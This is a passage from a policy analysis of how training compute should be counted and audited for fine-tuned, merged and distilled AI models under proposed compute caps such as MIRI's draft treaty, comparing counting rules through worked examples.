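| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, possible parents and controls | More than 600 models, up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of reports correct; 80–90% of relationships found |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Suspect's token probabilities; parent's training data in order | More than 40 fine-tunes, 1 to 12 billion parameters | p-value of about 10^-8 or less in all but six cases |

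### Merged models

A weight test can connect a merged model to the base its parents share, but it cannot easily show which fine-tunes went into the merge. Every fine-tune of that base will match, including those that contributed nothing.

The auditor can instead repeat the merge, since averaging takes almost no compute. If the developer declares the parents, the method and the settings, the auditor can produce the same weights and compare them number by number with the developer's. Methods that drop changes at random also require the random seed. If the developer trained the merged model further, the auditor needs a checkpoint from immediately after the merge.

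If the developer declares the parents but not the proportions, the auditor can often calculate the proportions. Task arithmetic has only one unknown multiplier for each parent and billions of weights to check it against, so the correct list of parents should reproduce the merged model's weights almost exactly. A large difference would point to a missing parent, a different method or later training. This test follows from the merging formula, but a regulator would have to measure its error rate on real models before using it to ban a model.

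Neither method can identify a parent whose weights the auditor doesn't have. Mixtures of experts should be easier to trace than averaged models, because each expert keeps its own weights. In a comparable case, Zhu and colleagues found signs of shared parts in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B.

### Distilled models

A distilled student shares weights with its teacher only if it started from them. Zhu and colleagues classify a student that started from other weights as independent of its teacher, so a negative result from their test is not evidence against distillation. The test can only identify the model that supplied the student's starting weights. For s1, that would be Qwen2.5, not Gemini, whose answers s1 was trained on.

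Researchers have begun to develop tests to identify a model's teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. In one version of the task, the software receives a student and several candidate teachers and has to pick the right one. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) describes a test based on signatures of the experts in mixture-of-experts models, which assumes that the auditor can query both teacher and student.

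Even an accurate test of this kind is limited evidence for a compute count. A multiple-choice test can identify the teacher only if it is one of the options, and an auditor cannot query a teacher that a company has never released. *Leave It to the Experts* defines distillation as training with a loss that compares the student with the teacher, and in its examples the loss compares the two models' outputs numerically. Fine-tuning on text the teacher has generated, the usual method when the teacher belongs to another company, fits that definition less clearly.

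Kuditipudi and colleagues' palimpsest test could in principle detect some students, since the teacher's text depends on its training run. But their results, from more than 40 models, are for fine-tunes, which inherit the parent's weights directly. The signal may be much weaker in a student trained on only a few thousand of the teacher's answers.

A positive result also doesn't show how the teacher's text got into the student's training data. The developer may have bought it, taken it without permission or collected it unknowingly from the web. Auditing the dataset helps little. Erben and colleagues consider it difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text and which model wrote it.

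The best evidence usually comes from the teacher's provider. If a developer declares 2 billion tokens of a teacher's text and the provider billed the developer for 10 billion, the auditor can ask about the other 8 billion. The developer may have discarded them or used them for something other than training. The industry reports of unauthorised distillation show that a provider can count a customer's requests without knowing which answers the customer trained on.

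If the rule counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, the auditor needs to know how many of the teacher's tokens the student learned from, but cannot determine this by testing the student.

### Parent records in public repositories

An auditor needs candidate parent models to run any of these tests, and public repositories are the obvious place to find them. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but these entries are self-reported. They may be missing or wrong, or may name only the most recent parent in a long chain.

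Nikolić and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the quality of these records. They built two benchmarks from popular Hugging Face models, a smaller one partly by hand and a larger one automatically, and rated the parent information in the larger one as less well verified. This is a reason for caution about relying on repository data, but it doesn't show how often that data is wrong.

A regulator could itself estimate the share of wrong entries to within about 5 percentage points by drawing 400 models at random and checking their declared parents with a weight test. Missing entries are easy to count, but filling one in means comparing the model with many possible parents. Some models also circulate outside the normal publishing process. Miqu-70B, for example, was a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed from its weights that it was related to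 Llama 2 70B.

### Training split across jobs or providers

Cloud companies can supply evidence that does not come from the developer. Because they charge for chip use, they know which chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues point out that this sets an upper limit on the customer's compute. Renting 4,000 H100s for 25 days gives at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed, which is below a cap of 10^25. The auditor would still have to add any inherited compute and check that the customer had no other chips.

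Developers may divide one training run among several jobs, accounts or cloud companies, so that no single record shows its full size. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. They propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, without seeing the customers' code or data. Software would use each job's size, speed and network traffic to judge whether it could be training. It would then add up the sizes of jobs that might belong together and refer any suspicious total to an inspector.

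Seferis and Fist support their proposal with analysis but have not tested it on real workloads. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs and that these companies will share reports, which so far happens only in part. They accept false alarms because few customers can afford such runs and an unnecessary inspection does little harm. Under a low cap, the system would have to track far smaller jobs from many more customers, so false alarms would be a greater burden.

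Adding up the compute from two jobs also doesn't prove that they trained the same model, since a customer may have trained two unrelated models in succession. An inspector who obtains the weights from both jobs can use Zhu and colleagues' test to check whether the two sets of weights are related, and the developer's checkpoints should show whether the second job continued the first.

Jurisdiction is another obstacle. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need voluntary reports or help from other governments. Cloud records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

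MIRI's agreement would rely less on declarations. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use, starting with whether they are training new models or running existing ones. Knowing this would help find undeclared training, but it would not reveal that a teacher model was generating answers to train a student model. Small fine-tunes and merges would also leave little trace in chip records.

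### What an auditor can establish today

The table assumes that the auditor can see the developer's records and, except where it states otherwise, the model's weights.

| Derived model | What an auditor can establish | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | That it shares an origin with a known model; an upper limit on the added compute if chip records are complete | The exact starting checkpoint and the amount of further training |
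| Fine-tuned, available only through an API | A probable parent, with some errors; stronger evidence if the parent's developer supplies its ordered data | The same, and whether the API runs the declared model |
| Merged | Whether the declared parents and method reproduce the weights | Parents that the auditor cannot obtain, and training after the merge if there is no checkpoint |
| Distilled | The source of any starting weights; the amount of text bought, if the teacher's provider cooperates | Usually the teacher's identity, how much of its text the student learned from, and any unreleased teacher |

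Employees are among the few people who can contradict a developer about an unreleased teacher model or an unrecorded training run. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest secure channels for anonymous reports. They also discuss chips that would log their own activity for inspectors. These logs could expose false compute totals and undeclared runs. In 2025 they judged that the technology was not yet available and that using it everywhere would require cooperation between governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

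## Choosing a counting rule for a prohibition

A model's compute total depends on the counting rule, so even if every developer kept honest records, a ban could prohibit harmless models (a false ban) or allow dangerous ones (a false permission). Under MIRI's draft agreement, a false ban could have serious consequences for the model's owner, because the authorities would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

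### Existing models under a cap

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 38 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Full-lineage counting therefore bans every fine-tune of it, and developers cannot lower the total by modifying the model. With last-run counting, a developer could train Llama on another 410 billion tokens before reaching the cap. That would allow nearly all fine-tunes, but also reinforcement learning on the scale DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

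Some arms treaties have required states to give up weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, which led the US and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But a government can count warships and watch a shipyard break them up, which it cannot do with files that thousands of people have copied, so MIRI's draft allows existing models.

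### Exemptions and their side effects

The simplest way to avoid banning existing models is to set the inherited compute of any model finished before a cut-off date to zero. Public release dates are easy to establish. For private weights, the law could require developers to deposit a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The main drawback is that a cut-off announced a year ahead gives every developer a reason to finish the largest model it can afford before then. Governments could avoid most of this by making the cut-off the day of the announcement.

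A cut-off date also makes sense only if the exempt models are safe enough to keep. MIRI did not consider the leading models of 2025 dangerous, but by the time an agreement took effect, the exemption would cover stronger ones.

An exemption for old weights needs a separate limit on added compute, or a developer could keep improving an exempt model indefinitely. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to each post-training run. If it applied to all compute added since the cut-off, a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's would exceed this limit more than sixfold, but distillation would hardly be affected. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples took about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so a developer could do it about 130 times. Although the limit would leave most distillation unrestricted, reinforcement learning is still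 worth restricting because developers were expanding it fastest. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

Exempting open resources works much like a cut-off date, but the exemption keeps growing as developers publish new models. Casper and colleagues argue that open resources set a "zero-effort floor" for what anyone can do, so counting them would not make those abilities scarcer. This holds for the published model but not for an improved version of it. They note that modest further development can substantially change a highly capable model, and suggest that regulators may want special rules for developers who start from an open model already over the threshold. A ban could exempt only resources published before the cut-off and apply the limit on additions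 to whatever developers build from them.

A minimum contribution would exclude a teacher that supplied only a little of the student's training data, but the amount of data is a poor guide to its effect. A company might have a large model label two million customer messages to train a program that sorts mail. The model s1 learned to reason from 1,000 examples. A minimum of 10,000 examples would count the mail sorter's teacher and exclude s1's.

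A minimum based on the student works better. The law could ignore the teachers' compute if the student's own training, including its starting weights, took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no report. That would exempt most small classifiers, but not s1, whose starting weights took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The minimum would have to fall as small models improve.

Narrow-purpose exemptions would allow models built for a specific task even if their total compute exceeds the cap. MIRI's agreement leaves such exemptions to the director of its technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. Either procedure could handle a few large projects each year, but not tens of thousands of fine-tunes.

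The law would also have to define "narrow", which is hard. A former US rule, for example, set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping such data below half of the total. It names two models, Galactica-120B and an adapted Llama, that could work with biological sequences although most of their training data was of other kinds. A ban could instead define "narrow" by what the model can output. Under that definition, a classifier that can only choose among 20 labels is narrow whatever its training data, but a Llama fine-tuned for Welsh is not, because it can still write computer code.

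### Five models under five rules

The following cases assume a cap of 10^24 FLOP on making or possessing a model. They also assume that Llama 3.1 405B already exists when the law takes effect and that every other model is trained afterward. Whether each model is dangerous is assumed too, to show which rules give the right result.

- **Classifier.** A company has Llama label two million customer messages, totalling a billion tokens. It then trains a 100-million-parameter model to sort messages into 20 categories. The model is harmless.
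- **Welsh Llama.** A student fine-tunes Llama on 100 million tokens of Welsh. The result is no more dangerous than Llama itself.
- **General student.** A developer trains a 14-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of Llama's answers. It turns out to be dangerous.
- **Chain.** A base model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Twelve companies in turn each add 5 × 10^22 of reinforcement learning on long, independent tasks. The last version is dangerous.
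- **Merge.** Five companies each use 8 × 10^22 FLOP to teach a different language to a base model that took 7 × 10^23. Somebody averages the results. The merged model is a harmless translator.

"Weights and data" in the table refers to the European Commission's approach, which counts compute for every training run that contributed to the weights and for generating unpublished synthetic data, but not for training the teacher model. Shared runs count once.

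| Model | Last run (FLOP) | Weights and data (FLOP) | Full lineage (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 6 × 10^17 | 8.1 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Welsh Llama | 2.4 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| General student | 1.7 × 10^21 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Chain | 5 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Merge | Practically 0 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The next table gives the results, including MIRI's separate limits on each run and a combined rule. The combined rule starts from weights and data, counts pre-existing weights as zero compute, and limits later additions to those weights to a total of 10^23 FLOP. It also bans any new model that learned from a teacher above the cap, unless the student's own total is below 10^22 FLOP.

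| Rule | Classifier | Welsh Llama | General student | Chain | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last run | Legal | Legal | False permission | False permission | Legal |
| MIRI's limits on each run | Legal | Legal | False permission | False permission, unless inspectors refuse a run | Legal |
| Weights and data | Legal | False ban | False permission | Banned | False ban |
| Full lineage | False ban | False ban | Banned | Banned | False ban |
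| Combined rule | Legal | Legal | Banned | Banned | False ban |

The combined rule makes the fewest errors here, partly because the exemptions fit these cases. It would make one more if the general student were harmless. A homework tutor of the same size, taught by the same model with the same amount of text, would have the same total as the dangerous student, so every rule in the table treats the two identically. Only testing what the models can do would distinguish them.

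The number of errors also matters less than their cost. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, B is the cost of banning a harmless model and H is the harm from permitting a dangerous one, a ban is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B ÷ (B + H)

If a false permission is 1,000 times as harmful as a false ban, the law should ban any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Scher and colleagues regard superintelligence as a threat to everyone alive, which makes the harm from a false permission enormous and supports a strict rule. But even a very low threshold does not justify banning the mail sorter, whose chance of being dangerous is practically zero. False bans also become more harmful when there are many of them. If a law banned all 80,000-plus modified Llama models, inspectors would spend most of their time on harmless cases, and people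 who thought the law absurd would have less reason to obey it.

### Should a student inherit its teacher's compute?

The argument for full inheritance is that a large model needs little compute to teach a small one. Llama would use about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to generate the general student's 20 billion tokens. Generating separate material for 100 such students would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4% of the compute used to train Llama. If the teacher's training doesn't count, one large run can supply any number of capable small models, each below the cap and able to run on hardware that is hard to monitor.

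A distilled student may also lack its teacher's safety measures. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes a "capability–governance asymmetry", in which a student recovers the teacher's useful abilities without the controls that kept the teacher reliable. This can happen even when the student's outputs closely match the teacher's on a sample of inputs. The risk is greater when the teacher's safety depends mainly on filters around the model, because the student does not copy them. On this argument, a student can be riskier than its legally permitted teacher.

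Opponents can reply that the ban should deal with teachers directly. If the cap works, the only teachers above it are existing models that governments decided to tolerate. A student usually has less general ability than its teacher, so copying a tolerated model should add little danger. If the teacher is illegal, the law can ban its students for that reason, without adding up their FLOP. This reply is persuasive as long as the tolerated models are safe to copy without their safeguards. It is weaker if developers then improve the students by other means.

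The main objection to inheritance is that compute doesn't measure what the student learned. Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP counts in full towards both the classifier, which learned to choose among 20 categories, and the general student, which learned to reason. Supporters can answer that a ban needs a warning sign more than an exact measurement, and that an overcount is the safer error when an undercount could be catastrophic. That justifies stopping the general student until someone has examined it, but not stopping the classifier, because an inspector can see from the classifier's design that it can only choose among its 20 categories.

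Full inheritance would also become harder to apply as more of the world's text comes from large models. Under the strictest reading of Aguirre's method, a single web page written by Llama would add 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to any model trained on it. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nearly every new model trained on recent web text would be illegal, however small. Some supporters of a ban might welcome that, but a law with that aim could prohibit training without counting compute.

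A supporter of inheritance could limit it to text that the developer generated, bought or deliberately selected because a large model wrote it. This would protect developers who collect such text from the web by accident. But deliberate selection would be difficult to prove. If someone published 1,000 worked solutions as good as s1's, a developer could mix them into a large collection of web pages and claim not to have noticed them. An auditor with only the finished model could rarely disprove that claim.

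These arguments support counting all of a parent model's compute when a new model starts from its weights, but not when the new model only trains on its outputs. A model that starts from its parent's weights has most of what the parent learned, and an auditor can usually confirm where the weights came from. A model trained on outputs may have learned a great deal from them or almost nothing. For these models, it makes more sense to require approval based on the teacher's size than to add the teacher's compute to the student's total.

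### Hooker's objection to compute thresholds

Hooker rejects compute thresholds in their current form, regardless of how regulators count compute. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict a model's error on text, but not when particular abilities will appear. Programming ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically.

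Some of this evidence concerns model size, not training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a much larger model trained on less, so the fact that Aya outperformed BLOOM doesn't by itself show that compute is a poor guide. But the rising leaderboard scores show that better data and methods, or longer training, can make small models much stronger, which is enough to undermine a fixed limit on model size. Some of the gain may also have come from distillation, which Hooker lists among the techniques that reduce the need for training compute.

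She also objects that thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when answering, and cites an estimate that methods such as longer reasoning bring gains of five to twenty times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per token, and they consider the effect of raising inference compute a thousandfold. A model that complied with MIRI's cap could therefore perform far better than one would expect from its training compute.

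Hooker recommends replacing the fixed number with a percentile. Regulators would combine several measures in a risk index and examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with wages. The method suits audits, the use she proposes, but it would make a poor ban. If developers released 200 models in a year, a ban on the top 5% would outlaw ten of them even if all 200 were harmless. If all the models became more dangerous together, the cutoff would rise with them and 190 would remain legal. Developers also couldn't know before training whether a model would be banned.

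MIRI accepts most of Hooker's criticisms of FLOP thresholds and cites her essay in its own list of their limitations. It still prefers thresholds because regulators can apply them before a dangerous model exists. It adds that compute should track ability more closely under its agreement, which restricts research into better algorithms and, to some extent, better data. This answers the concern about new methods well, but is less convincing for distillation, which the agreement would probably still allow.

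Others defend thresholds for similar reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that supports a pause in AI development, favours them because they are objective and apply early, but concedes that new designs and training methods would soon make any fixed number out of date. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs in use. It concludes that training compute is still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but can't govern what happens after training. For derived models, this supports investigating when the total is high, without treating a low total as proof of safety.

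### Tests, teachers and developers

Capability tests could correct some of the errors in the table. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors can request copies of a model during any reported run and pause the training if they see worrying abilities. It also provides for evaluations of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In the chain, each company's run is above 10^22, so inspectors could test every version and stop the training before the last one. They would probably miss the general student, because its pre-training is large enough to report but the fine-tuning that makes it dangerous takes only 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so nobody has to submit the finished model for testing. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold doesn't depend on a reported training run, and a ban could include a similar power.

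Regulators should trust tests more when they reveal a dangerous ability than when they find none because, as MIRI warns, evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do. A ban could therefore prohibit a low-compute model on the basis of a test result, but require stronger evidence before legalising a model above the cap. For the merged translator, regulators could ask the developer to show that the model does no better on dangerous tasks than models that are already legal, which is easier to establish than safety in general.

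Limits on access to teachers would try to prevent the transfer itself. A provider can hide a model's full reasoning, withhold token probabilities and block customers who send suspiciously many requests. These measures make on-policy distillation much harder but are less effective against learning from text. Any quota low enough to stop a customer from collecting 1,000 good answers would also stop ordinary business use. Customers can also spread their requests over many accounts, as Anthropic alleges its competitors did. Providers can't limit access to models whose weights are public, and these include most of the existing models that MIRI's draft would leave in use.

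If a teacher model is dangerous, limiting distillation is not enough. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, governments must control its use as well as further training. They want a ban in place before that point, partly because controls on use would be more invasive.

Policymakers could also regulate developers instead of models. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might do this, or treat a "model family" as a unit, because closely related models often behave alike and separate procedures would be redundant. Epoch AI also suggests rules for organisations, which would avoid some disputes about what compute to count. A company would have one compute budget for everything it trained in a fixed period, so it wouldn't matter whether the company called a run pre-training or fine-tuning, or which model an experiment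 helped.

A budget doesn't solve the problem of inherited compute, because a small company can start from weights that someone else trained. The twelve companies in the chain could each stay within a generous budget. The budget would also have to distinguish training from use, because generating a trillion tokens a day for customers with Llama would use almost all of a 10^24 cap every day. A company with enough compute to serve those customers would have enough to train a banned model, so inspectors would still need to know how it was using its chips. Budgets would work best as an addition to a limit on models, mainly to restrict companies that train many candidates or split runs among subsidiaries.

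### Lowering the cap as methods improve

A fixed cap becomes weaker as developers learn to get more from each FLOP. To offset the threefold yearly improvement MIRI cites, regulators would have to lower MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. After a little over four years, the cap would reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting now begins. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink too. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually become a concern.

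Lowering the cap creates a new problem for models with a long lineage. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year. If a falling cap applies to possession, the model becomes illegal within a year although nobody has changed it. The law could instead keep the original cap and multiply each run's compute by three for every year between the law taking effect and the run, to reflect the methods available at the time. If a developer adds 10^23 FLOP after two years, the adjusted total is 6 × 10^23 + 9 × 10^23, or 1.5 × 10^24, which is over the cap. The unmodified base model stays legal.

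The factor of three is only an average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress. They are particularly concerned about a future method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because it might arrive with little warning. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months. Even this could be too slow if one discovery made small derived models much stronger.

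A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need compute for experiments. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each, he estimated how much compute the paper that introduced it used and how fast the hardware was. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them required many chips.

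Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's agreement, then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict cap. He found they could have developed about half, whether the cap was the total compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or hardware equal to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically and that governments would need other measures too.

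Barnett's caps are stricter than a cap on individual models because they limit all the compute a researcher uses over a period, while a cap on each model would allow any number of small experiments. The estimate of one half could be too low, since researchers short of compute would probably find ways to test their ideas with less. It could also be too high, because Barnett counts only published experiments and leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and the earlier research behind each idea. Counting innovations this way is much like last-run counting for models. He also leaves out post-training, so the study does not show how a cap would affect research into distillation or reinforcement learning, the methods that matter most for derived models.

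The compute used for innovations also grew, about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a measurable amount. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's cap, and Barnett accepts that caps at that level might slow progress. The projection assumes that researchers use more compute because they need it, but they may use more because they have more available.

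Later research suggests that a cap could reduce the benefit of innovations even if it doesn't prevent their discovery. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations that help about equally at any scale from those that help little or even do harm until developers use much more compute. Barnett's count gives both kinds the same weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations that depend on scale could explain most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. They were the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A developer restricted to small runs would have gained much less from either.

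If this is right, the compute needed for a given ability falls more slowly for small models than the threefold average suggests, and a cap that fell threefold each year would become stricter than intended. But the estimate relies on extrapolation and covers only pre-training. A small model can also benefit from methods that work only at large scale by learning from a large teacher trained with them. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues maintain that their agreement would be technically sufficient if adopted immediately, but acknowledge that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective.
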